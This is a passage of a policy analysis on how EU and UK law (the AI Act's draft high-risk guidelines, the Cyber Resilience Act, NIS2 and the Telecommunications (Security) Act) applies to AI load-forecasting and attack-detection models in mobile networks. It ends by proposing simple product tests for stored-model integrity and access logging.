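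*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises when the European Commission proposes to class AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The system must be a safety component, its use must concern the management and operation of critical infrastructure, and a national government must have designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The briefing draws on the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and no final version appears to have followed.

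Under the draft, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, but systems that predict network load, optimise the network or are used only for cybersecurity are not. The cell-load model and the attack detector would therefore not be high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to them.

It is less clear whether the load model is a safety component if it can switch off cells. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component, but it becomes one if its failure would endanger health and safety. If the model wrongly switches off 40 neighbouring cells during the evening rush, people in the city centre may be unable to call an ambulance.

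Under the draft guidelines, a system is a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which a load forecast does not do. The Commission published the draft before the EU adopted the Omnibus, so the final version may differ. An operator has a stronger case that the rules do not apply to its model if a fixed limit prevents the model from switching off adjacent cells together.

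A base station could in principle also be high-risk as a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. The Omnibus narrows this criterion too, because an assessment required solely for risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer counts.

According to McCann FitzGerald, an operator does not have to tell its vendor that it is a critical entity, and can instead require compliance with the AI Act's high-risk rules in its purchasing documents. A vendor could therefore sell the same safety system to two operators and face the Act's duties for only one of them. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those used by public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

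**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers far more of the equipment in a network. Manufacturers will have to keep data in their products confidential and protect data, programs and configuration from unauthorised changes. The law doesn't name weights or hyperparameters, but weights are data, and a detector's threshold is part of its configuration. Manufacturers must also list the software components in each product and fix vulnerabilities during its support period. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces the European Commission's practical advice on meeting these duties.

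The Act applies to products that companies supply commercially. If vendor A sells an NWDAF with a load model inside, the whole product has to comply. If the operator trains a model for its own use, the NWDAF still has to comply, but the Act probably doesn't cover the model.

**NIS2** fills some of that gap because it regulates the operator. It covers public mobile networks of any size and requires measures such as access control, asset management, encryption, backups and checks on suppliers. Models fall under these duties as part of the operator's systems. But an operator that leaves its models out of its inventory may not realise this, and an inspector who relies on the inventory won't see them.

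Operators must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and give details within 72 hours. A blackout in 40 cells would clearly qualify. The theft of a model could qualify if it caused the vendor considerable damage, but the operator must judge this and may not know what the model is worth. Some thefts could therefore go unreported even where the law works as intended.

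### The UK's telecoms security rules

In Britain, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 places the main duty on operators. Regulations in force since October 2022 set out what they must do, and a government code of practice describes how. An operator may depart from the code, but the regulator, Ofcom, can demand an explanation. In the original code, the deadlines for the largest operators run from March 2024 to March 2028. Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10 per cent of its relevant turnover.

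The regulations have no section on AI, but a rule on tools that analyse a network's use or operation in real time seems to cover it unintentionally. Operators must make sure that nobody can access such tools from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and must not keep them on equipment there. An NWDAF that makes live forecasts and a RIC both appear to fit this description. If so, a supplier could not use technicians in China to maintain a British operator's load model remotely.

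Operators must also keep certain logs of access to the network's most critical functions for at least 13 months. These logs would help trace who replaced a model during that period, but they would cover only part of an intrusion as long as the one at SK Telecom.

The British telecoms law differs from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act mainly in making the operator, rather than the vendor, answer to the regulator. If a product stores weights carelessly, the operator is responsible under the British law for having chosen it, and can pass the duty on to the vendor only through their contract.

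### Are general security duties enough?

Ericsson argues for relying mainly on general duties, saying that mobile networks already face comprehensive security and privacy rules, which also affect the AI inside them. It adds that conventional controls are the first layer of defence and also stop some attacks on AI. It therefore warns governments not to slow innovation by over-regulating.

Ericsson gives no figures for innovation lost to regulation, and as a vendor it would bear part of the cost of new rules. Its point about conventional controls has better evidence behind it, including the unencrypted passwords at SK Telecom and the NCSC's findings on AI-assisted attacks. An operator would be wrong to neglect passwords in favor of differential privacy.

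The state of the research is another reason to avoid detailed laws. Ericsson notes that methods for attacking and defending AI are still under study, so their suitability has to be checked case by case. If a legislature had required distillation when it looked like a good defence for classifiers, vendors would now have to use a method that stronger attacks have broken.

Ericsson expects AI-specific regulations to add requirements for mobile networks, and it asks governments to include AI risks in the assessments that existing laws require. It does not oppose all AI-specific rules; the disagreement is over how much detail they should contain.

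Supporters of AI-specific requirements argue that some attacks succeed even when everyone meets the general duties. EN 304 223 justifies its separate rules by citing risks such as data poisoning and the different ways AI systems manage data. Cadzow's presentation in *Polish presidency AI workshop* lists an ETSI project on the grounds that AI may cause security and privacy problems specific to telecoms. The earlier experiments with false reports and copied models support this view, since encryption and authentication would not have stopped those attacks. However, these were laboratory experiments, not attacks on real operators.

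The NWDAF test specification is stronger evidence because it comes from industry practice. Telecom companies had general security duties the whole time 3GPP was writing and revising it, yet it has no test aimed at a stored model. General duties protect models only if someone works out what they require for a model, and nobody had done that for this specification.

Product tests would be a better place for that detail than legislation, because 3GPP can revise a test much faster than a parliament can amend a law. It could start with three:

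- Change one bit of a stored model, and check that the NWDAF refuses to load it.
- Request a model from an AnLF that isn't on its list, and check that the request fails.
- Change a detector's threshold, and check that the log shows the old value, the new value and the account that made the change.

These tests would be cheap and don't depend on unsettled research. Resistance to poisoning is not ready for a pass mark, because there is no agreement on how many false reports a load model should withstand.
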